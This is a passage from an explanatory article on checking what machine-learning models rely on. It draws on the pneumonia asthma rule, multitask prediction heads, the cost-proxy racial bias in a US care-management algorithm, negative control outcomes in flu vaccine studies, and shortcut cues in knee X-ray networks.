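These two quantities are uncorrelated. If A is 3 and B is 1, the extra variable is σ(2) = 0.88 and the main target is σ(4) = 0.98. If A is −1 and B is −3, the extra variable is still 0.88 but the main target is 0.02. Whatever the value of A − B, A + B is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the extra variable alone is useless for predicting the main target.

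| Use of σ(A − B) | Average error on σ(A + B), 50 trials |
|---|---|
| Not used | 0.0648 |
| Extra input | 0.0647 |
| Extra output | 0.0631 |

Using the extra variable as an output reduced the error by about 2.6%, which was statistically significant, while using it as an input made no significant difference. To predict A − B, a network must decode both A and B, and it can then add them as easily as subtract them. An extra input gives the network one number per example, whereas an extra output makes it learn how that number depends on the other inputs.

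Caruana and de Sa replaced the extra variable with direct but noisy measurements of A and B. With little noise, these measurements were more useful as inputs, because the network could skip the decoding. With more noise, they were more useful as outputs, and at some noise levels using them as inputs was worse than leaving them out. A network passes some of the noise in its inputs on to its prediction, but it tends to average out the noise in outputs it has to predict. This accounts for the pneumonia finding, because predicted laboratory results are noisy inputs.

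If training a network to predict a second target improves its prediction of the first, predicting the two probably requires some of the same intermediate quantities. The improvement doesn't show that the targets are correlated or that either causes the other. If adding the second target doesn't help, the network may have already learned those quantities without it.

### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how a dangerous pattern in pneumonia data came to light during a large project in the mid-1990s that compared machine-learning methods for predicting deaths from the disease. The most accurate models were neural networks with several outputs. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple method that computes a weighted sum. On the set of 14,199 patients, their AUC was only about 0.02 higher.

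Another method in the project produced readable rules, including one that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with a history of asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. But a doctor who used the rule to decide whom to send home would withhold the care that had lowered their risk.

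The project team chose logistic regression for use with patients. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but anyone could see the weight on asthma and change it. The team could also have repaired the networks, for example by removing asthma from the inputs, but it worried that the networks might contain similar patterns nobody had noticed. Pregnant women, for instance, might receive unusually intensive care and therefore look safe.

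Caruana, Lou and colleagues write that if the rule learner had found the pattern, then "certainly the neural nets had learned it, too". They report no test of this inference, but it is plausible because logistic regression found the pattern, as did a newer model they trained on the 14,199 patients. An easy, direct test would have been to change the asthma entry in a patient's record from "yes" to "no", leave everything else alone and see whether the predicted risk went up. This test needs no second target, but someone has to suspect asthma before running it.

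In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997), the error rates of all the models were within 1% of each other, so the accuracy scores gave no reason for suspicion. If asthmatics' predicted laboratory results, such as blood gases, were worse than those of other patients with the same predicted risk of death, someone might have asked why so few asthmatics died. But people would have had to look at outputs they normally discarded, and laboratory results do not show who went to intensive care.

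The newer model predicts the log-odds of death, log(p/(1 − p)), as a sum of separate terms:

β₀ + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j)

Each f_j is a curve for one input, such as age, and each f_ij covers a pair of inputs. A doctor can look at every curve and delete or redraw any that make no sense. The model's AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, so it was about as accurate as the old networks seem to have been. It also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care, but the curves can't confirm this because they only show what the model adds or subtracts for each condition. Finding the reason requires information about treatment.

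### What a treatment head would have shown

Suppose, then, that the network had a second head that predicted admission to intensive care. The following numbers are invented. Of 100 pneumonia patients with asthma, 90 go to intensive care, and 5% of them die. The other 10 do not, and 25% of them die. The average death rate is therefore 7% (4.5 + 2.5 deaths per 100 patients), compared with 11% for all patients, 20% of whom go to intensive care.

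For a typical asthmatic, an accurate network would predict a 7% risk of death and a 90% chance of intensive care. This combination is strange because doctors normally reserve intensive care for patients in danger. An investigator could search for it without knowing anything about asthma, by listing every group of patients with a low predicted risk of death and a high predicted chance of treatment. The list might include patients with chronic lung disease, or the pregnant women the project team worried about. Being able to search without first suspecting a particular group is the main advantage of a treatment head over the simple test of changing one entry in the record.

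The combination is a reason to investigate, but it has more than one explanation. Perhaps asthmatics really are at low risk, intensive care makes no difference to them, and doctors admit them out of caution. Then 7% would die with or without intensive care, and both heads would make exactly the same predictions as before. If a is the death rate among asthmatics who receive intensive care and b is the rate among those who do not, the two heads reveal only that

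0.9a + 0.1b = 0.07

This equation holds if a is 5% and b is 25%, but also if both are 7%, or if a is zero and b is 70%.

A network that predicts death separately for treated and untreated patients could distinguish these cases in principle. But the estimate for untreated asthmatics would depend on ten people. If three of the ten died, a 95% confidence interval for the death rate would run from about 7% to 65%.

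More data would narrow this interval but wouldn't correct for how doctors chose which asthmatics to leave out of intensive care. They probably chose the healthiest, so the 90 who were admitted might have died at a much higher rate than 25% without it. If we assume nothing about those 90, anywhere from none to all of them might have died. We also expect 2.5 deaths among the other ten, so the death rate if no asthmatic received intensive care could be anywhere from 2.5% to 92.5%. The width of this range always equals the share of patients who received the treatment, so the data give the least information about untreated risk when nearly everyone is treated.

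The pneumonia models were meant to help decide which patients to admit to hospital, but every patient in the database had been admitted. No extra output trained on these data could therefore have shown how asthmatics would fare if treated at home.

Treatment data can also show the opposite pattern. *Annotation-Assisted Learning of Treatment Policies From Multimodal Electronic Health Records* (2025) includes hospital data in which 16.4% of patients who received antibiotics died, against 11.0% of those who did not. The paper attributes this to confounding, because doctors give antibiotics to patients with suspected severe infections, who are more likely to die anyway. A model with a treatment head would predict both high risk and frequent treatment for these patients. The two are expected together, so a search for strange combinations would miss these patients, even though the death rates are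 as misleading about the effect of treatment as they are for asthma.

### Newer models that predict both care and outcome

Several recent clinical models predict something about care as well as the patient's outcome, but use the extra prediction for purposes other than explanation. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues, 2025) used the records of 31,692 intensive-care patients. Its network has separate heads for survival, the time until the next laboratory test, and which of 21 tests doctors will order. The last two are similar to a treatment head, because doctors tend to test a patient more often when they are worried.

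The purpose was to keep predictions accurate when hospital routines change. The researchers trained one version on patients admitted on weekdays and another on those admitted at weekends, then tested both on weekend patients. They compared the versions by C-index, which is similar to AUC but accounts for when patients die. The gap between the two versions was 0.011, compared with 0.016 for a network that ignored the timing and choice of tests. However, a network that received this information as inputs, without the extra heads, had the same gap of 0.011. The extra heads did better on deaths within 30 days (0.013 against 0.021), but the standard deviations were about 0.01, so this is weak evidence.

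Jeanselme and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that a network's vulnerability to very small changes in the input should shrink in proportion to 1/√M, where M is the number of outputs, as long as the outputs respond to the input in unrelated ways. If they all respond in the same way, extra outputs give no protection. The researchers acknowledge that differences between real hospitals are unlikely to be that small.

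*Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (2026) trains a network to recommend treatments and to predict death in hospital after the first 72 hours. Training on each task improved performance on the other. As in the pneumonia work, the benefit comes from a better shared representation. Any comparison of the two heads would also have to account for their different training data, because the outcome head learns only from patients who survived the first 72 hours, while the treatment head also learns from those who died earlier.

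*SAFER* (2025) comes closest to estimating what would happen under different care. It trains a separate network to predict death from a patient's features and actual treatment, then replaces the actual treatment with a recommended one and measures how the predicted risk changes. To interpret this change as the effect of the treatment, the paper assumes no unmeasured confounding, meaning that patients with the same recorded features who received different treatments would have fared equally well, on average, under the same treatment. In the asthma example, such a network would predict a 25% risk without intensive care, which would be right only if the ten untreated patients were otherwise like the 90 treated ones.

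Some pneumonia researchers have changed the main target instead. Odeyemi, Lal and colleagues (2024), in *Early machine learning prediction of hospitalized patients at low risk*, point out that existing tools focus on predicting death and often neglect whether patients need advanced help with breathing. Their model, developed on 4,379 patients, counts a patient as low-risk only if neither outcome is likely. Gyimah, Pudasaini and colleagues (2026), in *Early Machine Learning-Based Identification of Hospitalized Patients at Low Risk*, tested the model on data from another hospital.

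A combined target of this kind would remove the asthma problem. If it counted either death or intensive care as a bad outcome, 92.5 of the 100 invented asthmatics would have one, and no model would rate them as low-risk. But the target would then depend on what doctors do. If a hospital sends all asthmatics to intensive care as a precaution, the model will rate them as high-risk whether they need it or not. Caruana, Lou and colleagues mention relabelling asthmatics as deaths as a possible repair, but raise the same objection to it. Relabelling would make the networks predict a higher risk for asthmatics, but it would confuse care with death. Separate heads for death and treatment avoid this by predicting each one separately.

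### A second disease can change what a network relies on

In the pneumonia work, extra outputs produced small gains on patients from the same hospitals, but they can make a bigger difference when a model is used at new hospitals. In *Towards Generalizable Machine Learning for Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Multi-task learning*, Ghamizi, Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues trained networks on CheXpert to detect one or two of seven lung and heart conditions, and tested them on X-rays from other collections. They report that adding a second condition changed the AUC for the first by between −10% and +15%. Their detailed results range even more widely, from −16 to +15 on NIH-CXR14 and from −24 to +18 on PadChest.

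The clearest example is oedema, or fluid in the lungs. One network learned to detect it together with consolidation, where fluid or other material replaces the air in part of the lung. Another learned to detect it together with effusion, which is fluid around the lungs. The first network was 1% worse than the second at detecting oedema on CheXpert, but 15% better on NIH-CXR14. Across all the pairs, gains on CheXpert and gains on NIH-CXR14 were almost uncorrelated (0.06). The two oedema networks must therefore have learned to use the images differently, and the ordinary test score did not predict which would work better elsewhere.

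This resembles the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues found when they changed only the random seed, and random variation may account for part of the result. Ghamizi and colleagues appear to have trained only one network for each combination, so their figures don't separate the effect of the second disease from chance. Some of the figures also conflict. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, one table shows an improvement on NIH-CXR14 with every possible partner, but another gives an AUC of 0.708 for atelectasis alone and 0.693 for the best pair. The sizes of the gains are therefore doubtful.

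Ghamizi and colleagues found a way to choose a partner without data from the new hospital. They first trained a network on the possible partner, then adapted it to the main disease by retraining either the whole network or only its last part. The more that retraining the whole network outperformed retraining the last part on CheXpert, the more the partner tended to help on NIH-CXR14 in joint training (correlation 0.47). This comparison is useful for building a better model, but it doesn't identify the cue that made oedema detection fail elsewhere.

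### Heads that display intermediate steps

In some networks, however, an extra head shows part of how the main head reached its answer. Geva, Katz and colleagues (2021), in *What's in Your Head?*, studied language models that answer questions about a passage of text. One of their models has two main heads. The extraction head copies words or numbers from the passage, and the generation head calculates numbers that the passage doesn't contain. The extraction head learns only from questions whose answers appear in the passage.

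The researchers looked at what the extraction head outputs for the other questions. One passage lists the populations of several towns, and the question asks how many people live in Cahul, Soroca and Orhei combined. The generation head has to calculate the answer, 72,024. The extraction head would be useful if it selected the three numbers in the sum, 28,763, 22,196 and 21,065, although nobody trained it to do so.

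Geva and colleagues had people mark the numbers needed to answer 400 such questions. The extraction head found 56% of these numbers on average, and found the complete set for 41% of the questions. An extraction head trained without the generation head found 20% of the numbers on average, and the complete set for 10% of the questions. Joint training therefore changed the extraction head's behaviour on questions it was never trained to answer.

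They then tested whether the generation head depended on the selected numbers. For each question, they took the digit that the extraction head scored as most likely to begin an answer and swapped its internal representation with that of another digit chosen at random. This changed the final answer for 40.6% of 6,051 questions, while swapping two digits that the extraction head scored as irrelevant changed it for 0.03%. In 22% of the cases where the answer changed, the size of the change matched the difference between the two digits, such as 2 or 20 after swapping a 7 and a 9, compared with about 10% expected from guessing. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation between two outputs, because the researchers altered what one head had selected and observed the effect on the other.

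The effect depended on how much the heads shared. When Geva and colleagues gave the extraction head extra layers of its own, it found the complete set of numbers for only about a quarter of the questions, though the model answered just as well overall. A head with more independent capacity depends less on a representation that also suits the other head.

Results were weaker in a second experiment, where the main head answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether two bands formed in the same city, and the extraction head could point to the sentences containing the evidence. Its top five predictions included all the necessary sentences for 60.5% of the questions. But an extraction head trained on its own reached 53.9%, so most of this ability did not come from the yes-or-no head. Without that comparison, the result would have looked like a good explanation of the model's answers.

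The extraction head could display the steps of a calculation because it selects parts of the passage, and those steps were numbers in the passage. A head that predicts blood counts cannot output "this patient will go to intensive care". Even in the arithmetic experiment, the extraction head missed at least one number for 59% of the questions, so it would be an unreliable guide to any single answer. Geva and colleagues judged it by whether it selected the numbers that people considered necessary. They did not test whether it would also reveal a shortcut if the model used one.

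## Comparing two measures of the same goal

An investigator can compare targets without adding a head to the network. They need only a finished model's scores and later records of the same people, which let them check the scores against another measure of the model's goal. The best-known example involves a score that American hospitals use to choose patients for extra care.

### A health score that predicted cost

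Many US health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to help choose patients. The industry estimates that such tools score about 200 million people a year.

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital. Their sample had 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm uses data from a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. Its main target is the patient's total medical cost in the following year, a proxy label for the need for care. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the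 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The researchers tested whether the same score meant the same thing for Black and White patients. If R is the score and Y is an outcome, the score is calibrated across the two groups when

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

The two-hospital comparison held the diagnosis fixed and compared the model's outputs. This test checks whether Black and White patients with the same score have the same outcome on average, which suits a programme that selects patients by score. The researchers ran it for both cost and health, measuring health mainly by the number of active chronic conditions.

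| Patients with similar scores | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Cost, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The costs differed by only 3 to 4%, but Black patients at the 97th percentile had 26.3% more chronic conditions than White patients. This is because Black patients generated lower costs than equally ill White patients. They cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of conditions, and $1,144 less than those with the same specific conditions. They had lower costs for surgery and specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so the researchers point to other barriers, such as transport, work, mistrust of the health system and doctors' attitudes.

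Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a correction to estimate how much this affected selection. They replaced White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the Black and White patients at the threshold were equally sick. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, the share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

### Training on a different target

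The researchers also trained three new models on the hospital's data, because the simulation does not show what a retrained model would achieve. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up in the year. They trained all three the same way, and none used race. For each model, they then took the 3% of held-out patients with the highest scores and calculated their share of each outcome.

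| Model's target | Share of total cost | Share of avoidable cost | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients among those selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model predicted the other two outcomes reasonably well. For any one outcome, the models' performance differed by at most 4.4 percentage points, whereas the share of Black patients among those selected nearly doubled from one model to another. Still, the model for chronic conditions captured 41% more of those conditions than the cost model did, so the performance gaps are not trivial. Even that model selected far fewer Black patients than the simulated correction, presumably in part because the simulation used the conditions patients turned out to have, which is information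 no model has when it makes its predictions.

Doctors' judgement did little to correct the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Enrolled patients accounted for 3.3% of all active chronic conditions, compared with 3.4% under random selection. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the share of Black patients to 26.9% and the share of conditions to 6.4%. But enrolment also depended on administrative rules that the simulation left out.

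The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients across the country. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced the cost target with an index that combined cost and health, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. (Chicago Booth, the business school where one of the researchers worked at the time, gives 86% in its summary.)

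### Why no accuracy test on cost could have found this

An accuracy test on cost compares predicted costs with actual costs, perhaps separately for each race, but it does not measure how ill patients are. If Black patients' lower costs had been due to milder forms of the same diseases, the predictions, costs and accuracy figures could all have been the same as in the real data, but there would have been no unmet need to discover.

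Better prediction would not have helped either, because a perfect cost model would give the same score to a Black and a White patient with the same future cost, although the Black patient would on average be sicker. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that both cost as a measure and the model itself would have passed a conventional validity check. The chest drain model had learned a misleading cue for a diagnosis, whereas the problem with the cost model was that its target was a poor measure of need.

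*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) proves that improving a model's accuracy on a proxy can make it worse at predicting the real goal. For example, suppose a patient's cost, in thousands of dollars, equals need plus access to care, and 80% of need carries over to the next year.

| | Good access (+2) | Poor access (−2) |
|---|---|---|
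| Cost last year | 10 | 10 |
| Need last year | 8 | 12 |
| Need next year | 6.4 | 9.6 |
| Cost next year | 8.4 | 7.6 |

A model given only last year's cost predicts a cost of 8 for both patients. If it is also given their access to care, it can predict both costs exactly, but it then ranks the healthier patient first. In general, an extra input can make a model worse at predicting the real goal when, among people who are alike on the other inputs, the input correlates with the proxy and the real goal in opposite directions. If the model is linear in that input, leaving it out then reduces the average squared error on the real goal. Checking for these opposite correlations requires data on the real goal, or assumptions about it.

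Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict future cost, using a synthetic version of the hospital's records that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. One model used all 150 inputs, and the other used only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past costs and demographics. For every programme size they tested, the model with fewer inputs found more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases in the following year. It also selected more Black patients.

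The discrepancy between cost and illness does not by itself show which is the wrong target. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting cost was reasonable, since the programme was partly meant to save money. They prefer health because such programmes work mainly by preventing acute crises, and increase some costs, such as primary care. But the programme's real aim is to find the patients it would help most. Using either target assumes that the neediest patients benefit most, and comparing cost with illness cannot test this.

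### How many decisions depend on the target

D'Amour and colleagues showed that models with nearly equal scores on one target can behave differently. Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, compared this source of variation with the choice of target itself. They used the synthetic hospital data and trained a linear model for each of the three targets. They then combined the predictions, after putting them on a common scale:

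ŷ = α₁ ŷ_total cost + α₂ ŷ_avoidable cost + α₃ ŷ_conditions

The weights are never negative and add up to 1. Putting all the weight on one prediction is the same as choosing that target, and other weights give a compromise. For each patient, the researchers calculated the highest and lowest rank that any choice of weights could produce. A decision is ambiguous if some weights put the patient in the selected group and others do not.

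For a single target, a decision was ambiguous if it would change under any linear model whose error was within a small margin of the best model's. As this margin widened, the share of ambiguous decisions rose quickly and then levelled off, at slightly above 2% for total cost and just above 1% for chronic conditions. Across the three targets, the share was nearly 5%.

These percentages are not strictly comparable. The paper defines the single-target figures as shares of the patients selected, and the figure across targets as a share of all patients. Since the programme selects only a small fraction of patients, a common denominator would make the difference larger. On the other hand, the test across targets counts a disagreement between any two sets of weights, while the single-target test compares each model only with the best one.

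When the programme takes the top 10% of patients, more than half of those selected are the same whatever the weights. For the others, the choice of target in effect decides who gets help. Watson-Daniels and colleagues also looked for the weights that would select the most Black patients, and found them to be 5% on total cost and 95% on chronic conditions. That search shows how much the choice of target can change who is selected, but not which weights best reflect need.

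### When both measures share a bias

The main objection to the study of the cost algorithm is that its measure of health also depends on access to care. A chronic condition enters the records only if the patient sees a doctor who diagnoses it. If Black patients have worse access, the records may understate both how sick they are and how much spending they need.

The effect of unrecorded conditions on the gap depends on whose conditions are missed more often. Suppose doctors record 90% of White patients' conditions and 80% of Black patients'. The 3.8 and 4.8 recorded conditions at the 97th percentile would then correspond to 4.2 and 6.0 actual ones, so the true gap would be larger than the recorded one. If the rates were reversed, the actual numbers would be 4.8 and 5.3, and the true gap would be about 40% smaller than the recorded one. The gap would disappear if the recording rate for White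 patients were 79% of the rate for Black patients.

In *The Label Is Not the Disease*, Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026) found an exception to the assumption that disadvantaged patients have less complete records. They compared blood values with medical records for 186,449 people in UK Biobank, a research project that tested every participant's blood at enrolment, whether or not a doctor saw a need. They also trained models to choose which people without a recorded diagnosis to test. The models had the same inputs, but some learned from recorded diagnoses and others from the blood values.

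| | Diabetes | Chronic kidney disease | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with disease-range blood values but no record of the condition | 19% | 32% | 62% |
| Share of these whose condition entered the records within five years | 81% | 55% | 31% |
| Shortfall in cases found by the model trained on diagnoses, when testing the top 10% | 26% | 23% | 29% |

For anaemia, records were more complete among disadvantaged groups. Among participants with low haemoglobin, 57% of non-white people had a record of the condition, compared with 36% of white people. The rate for white participants was therefore 63% of the rate for non-white participants, a larger difference than would be needed to eliminate the gap in the American study. The most deprived fifth also had more complete records than the least deprived fifth. These results cover one condition in another country's health system, so they don't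 overturn the American study, but they mean that the direction of the bias needs checking.

The choice of measure also changed which anaemia model looked best. The model that best predicted later diagnoses was the worst of four at identifying people who already had low haemoglobin at enrolment. A hospital that judged its models by later diagnoses would have picked the wrong one for finding untreated cases.

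A single blood test can also be wrong. When the project retested people some years later, only 26% of those whose anaemia was still unrecorded still had low haemoglobin. But when Jeong and colleagues counted only more severe anaemia, the model trained on diagnoses missed even more cases relative to the other model (48% instead of 29%), so borderline values do not explain the shortfall.

### What laboratory values and deaths add

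Obermeyer and colleagues had measurements that do not depend on a recorded diagnosis. At the same score, Black patients' systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher, indicating worse diabetes. They also had higher cholesterol and more severe kidney failure and anaemia. These results make it unlikely that the gap in chronic conditions arose only because doctors recorded more of Black patients' illnesses. They are also evidence against the possibility that Black patients cost less because their diseases were milder.

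However, these values came from ordinary medical care, so they cover only patients whose doctors ordered the tests. The same blood value can also mean different things in different groups. Jeong and colleagues cite evidence that HbA1c may be higher in Black and South Asian people than in others with the same blood sugar, which matters for their own diabetes result. The model trained on blood values found 89% of the unrecorded cases among non-white participants, compared with 32% for the model trained on diagnoses. But it selected 74% of non-white participants without a diagnosis for testing to do so, and only about 3% of those it selected had a disease-range value.

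Deaths enter the records whether or not a patient had seen a doctor, so they avoid the problem of missing diagnoses. Obermeyer and colleagues used earlier studies to estimate that the differences in blood pressure and HbA1c would correspond to differences in mortality of 7.6% and 30%. They did not compare actual death rates at the same score. That comparison would be a useful check, but deaths also reflect treatment. As with the pneumonia patients who had asthma, a low death rate can mean either that patients needed little care or that they received a lot of it.

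Another approach is to combine several imperfect measures. Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues (2020), in *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes*, warn that removing a racial gap in one measure may not remove it in others. Using the synthetic hospital data, they first adjusted cost predictions so that two patients who differed only in race would get the same score. This narrowed the gap in chronic conditions only slightly. The gap became much smaller when they instead predicted health, treating it as a hidden variable that influences several measured outcomes, including cost and chronic conditions.

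Their method assumes that once health is fixed, the measures are independent:

p(Y₁, Y₂ | Y*) = p(Y₁ | Y*) p(Y₂ | Y*)

Poor access to care breaks this assumption, because it lowers both cost and the number of recorded diagnoses among equally healthy people. The model would then estimate that people with poor access are healthier than they are. The method can allow one measure to behave differently for Black patients, but it could not detect a bias common to all the measures, because there would be no unbiased measure to compare them with. Adding more outcomes from the same insurance claims is therefore less useful than adding one from a different source, such as a blood test that everyone receives.

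### Tests and rules in 2025 and 2026

In 2019, the researchers and the manufacturer planned to include better health measures in a future version of the algorithm. Recent studies have mostly re-analysed existing data or simulated new rules. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) applied a new metric, based on how easily a model can learn from each group's data, to the hospital example. Among patients with high predicted total cost, the metric differed between Black and White patients by 0.47 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.52). Among those with many predicted chronic conditions, it did not differ significantly, which supports the researchers' original choice of target. For lower-risk patients, however, the groups differed significantly on every target, including chronic conditions.

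A similar problem affects Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. A 2025 law requires states to make coverage for some adults depend on work or similar activities by January 2027, with an exemption for people who are "medically frail". States identify these people mainly from insurance claims, so they may miss disabled people who rarely see a doctor. Basu and Berkowitz (2026), in *Redesigning Medicaid frailty algorithms*, used a different measure, the disabilities that 75,043 Medicaid enrollees reported in a national survey. They estimate that existing state rules identify an average of 31.4% of disabled adults, ranging from 14.3% in Florida and Arizona to 45.4% in New York, and that a redesigned rule would identify 45.6%.

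These figures are simulated, because the survey is not linked to individual claims. Basu and Berkowitz assumed from earlier research that claims reveal a qualifying disability for 72% of White and 58% of Black enrollees, so the simulation was bound to produce racial gaps, and those gaps are not independent evidence of bias. Self-reported disability is also broader than the states' definitions of frailty, which probably makes the existing rules look worse.

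Federal anti-discrimination rules require healthcare organisations to make reasonable efforts to identify software that supports patient care decisions and has inputs measuring race, sex, age or certain other characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using it (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). A court later struck down parts of the rule, but LeadingAge's *HHS No Longer Enforcing Prohibition Against Gender Identity Discrimination* (2026) explains that those parts concerned the definition of sex discrimination. The duty to identify tools would probably cover the cost algorithm, because the algorithm used age and sex as inputs. But it did not use race, so an organisation that examined only the inputs would have missed the racial bias, which came from the prediction target.

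## Testing a model on outcomes it should not be able to predict

A good model for choosing patients should predict both cost and illness to some extent, but a sound analysis should not be able to predict a negative control outcome, such as later cataract operations in an analysis of collapsed lungs. Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen popularised this term in epidemiology in 2010. They took the idea from laboratory scientists, who often repeat an experiment without its active ingredient. If the effect still appears, the ingredient can't be the cause.

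### Flu vaccine and deaths before the flu season

Many studies had found that older people who got a flu vaccine were much less likely to die during the flu season. The vaccine could explain this, but frail people may also have been less likely to get vaccinated. *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors* (2005) followed 72,527 people aged 65 and over during an eight-year period and compared the vaccinated with the unvaccinated before, during and after each flu season. The table shows the risk for vaccinated people divided by the risk for unvaccinated people.

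| Relative risk | Before the season | During the season | After the season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from any cause | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Hospital admission for pneumonia | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

Vaccinated people were 44% less likely to die than unvaccinated people during the flu season, but 61% less likely to die before it, when there was hardly any flu for the vaccine to prevent. They must have been healthier to begin with, and this bias was large enough to explain the entire difference during the season. Adjusting for the diagnoses in medical records made the estimated differences even larger, so the records did not capture the differences in health that mattered.

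In a causal graph of this example, a person's health has arrows to vaccination, death before the season and death during the season. The study is meant to find out whether vaccination also has an arrow to death during the season. Vaccination has no arrow to death before the season, so the two can be associated only through health. That same path distorts the comparison during the season.

Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, give the two conditions that Lipsitch and his co-authors set for a negative control outcome:

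1. The supposed cause does not affect it, directly or indirectly.
2. It shares the sources of bias that affect the outcome of interest.

Deaths before the flu season meet both conditions. Lottery wins would meet only the first, because neither vaccination nor frailty affects them. Finding no link between vaccination and lottery wins therefore wouldn't show whether frailty had distorted the death rates. In general, data can't prove that a control shares the relevant biases, so the investigator has to argue that it does from knowledge of the subject.

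A negative control can also test whether an adjustment has worked. The medical news outlet MDedge describes a 2008 study by Michael Jackson and colleagues in which the flu vaccine at first seemed to reduce the risk of pneumonia by 40% before the flu season. This impossible benefit essentially disappeared after the researchers accounted for frail and sick patients, which made their adjusted results for the flu season more credible. *Spotlight influenza*, a study of older people in Finland, used hospital admissions for respiratory infections outside the flu season in the same way. It considered remaining confounding unlikely if the 95% confidence interval for the adjusted association included "no difference". This rule is too lenient when data are scarce, because the interval is then wide and will probably include "no difference" even if there is some bias.

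### Detecting a bias and correcting it

The control clearly shows that there was a bias, but an estimate corrected for it depends on how quickly the bias faded. It may have faded because the frailest unvaccinated people died early. If the bias before the flu season continued unchanged, the corrected ratio is 0.56/0.39 = 1.44, which would mean that the vaccine increased deaths by 44%. If we use the bias after the season instead, the ratio is 0.56/0.74 = 0.76, a 24% reduction. A value halfway between the two biases on a logarithmic scale gives 1.04, or almost no effect.

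Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, consider it probably unrealistic to assume that the control and the main outcome have equal biases. They examine several methods that avoid this assumption. One of them, the control outcome calibration approach, uses the outcome a person would have had without the exposure, Y(0), as a stand-in for all the confounders. Suppose the exposure A changes everyone's outcome by the same amount θ, so that Y(0) = Y − θA. Suppose also that the control outcome Z is unrelated to the exposure among people with the same Y(0). If the relationship is linear, then

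E[Z | A, Y] = β₀ + β₂(Y − θA)

In a regression of Z on A and Y, the coefficient of A is therefore β₁ = −β₂θ, and the effect of the exposure is θ = −β₁/β₂.

Penning de Vries and Groenwold show that this can easily fail. In one of their examples, the error grows in proportion to how much the effect varies between people, and a vaccine surely helps some people more than others. The estimate is also wrong if Y(0) does not capture all the relevant confounding or if the outcome is measured with random error. Other corrections need a negative control exposure as well, one that shares the confounders but can't affect the outcome.

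Many researchers do not explain even the simpler assumptions needed for detection. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls. The researchers didn't specify which type of bias they were looking for in 43.5% of the papers, and they explained why the control should share it in only 4.3%. Bots and colleagues recommend deciding before the analysis which results will count as finding no association.

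### Knee X-rays, beans and beer

In a 2024 study in *Scientific Reports*, Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling applied similar reasoning to neural networks. They trained ResNet18 networks, a simple standard type, to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided refried beans or beer. The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, funded by the US National Institutes of Health, according to *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, published by their institution, Dartmouth Health. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* gives the networks' AUC as 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer.

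A knee presumably doesn't show whether the patient eats beans, so the network must have found something else in the images that correlates with diet. One candidate is the clinical centre where the X-ray was taken. In *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) trained the same type of network on the same collection to identify the centre, and it was right more than 95% of the time. They also found that patients' characteristics and outcomes differed significantly between centres. If diets also differ, a network can predict who eats beans more accurately by recognising the centre.

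A simple calculation shows how much diets would have to differ between centres. Suppose two centres are the same size, and a share p of patients avoid beans at one and 1 − p at the other. A network that recognises only the centre will then have an AUC of p. To reach 0.63, 63% of patients would have to avoid beans at one centre and 37% at the other. For beer, the figures would have to be 73% and 27%, which seems too large a gap for location alone to explain. Sex is another likely cue for beer, since men tend to drink more of it and have larger knees.

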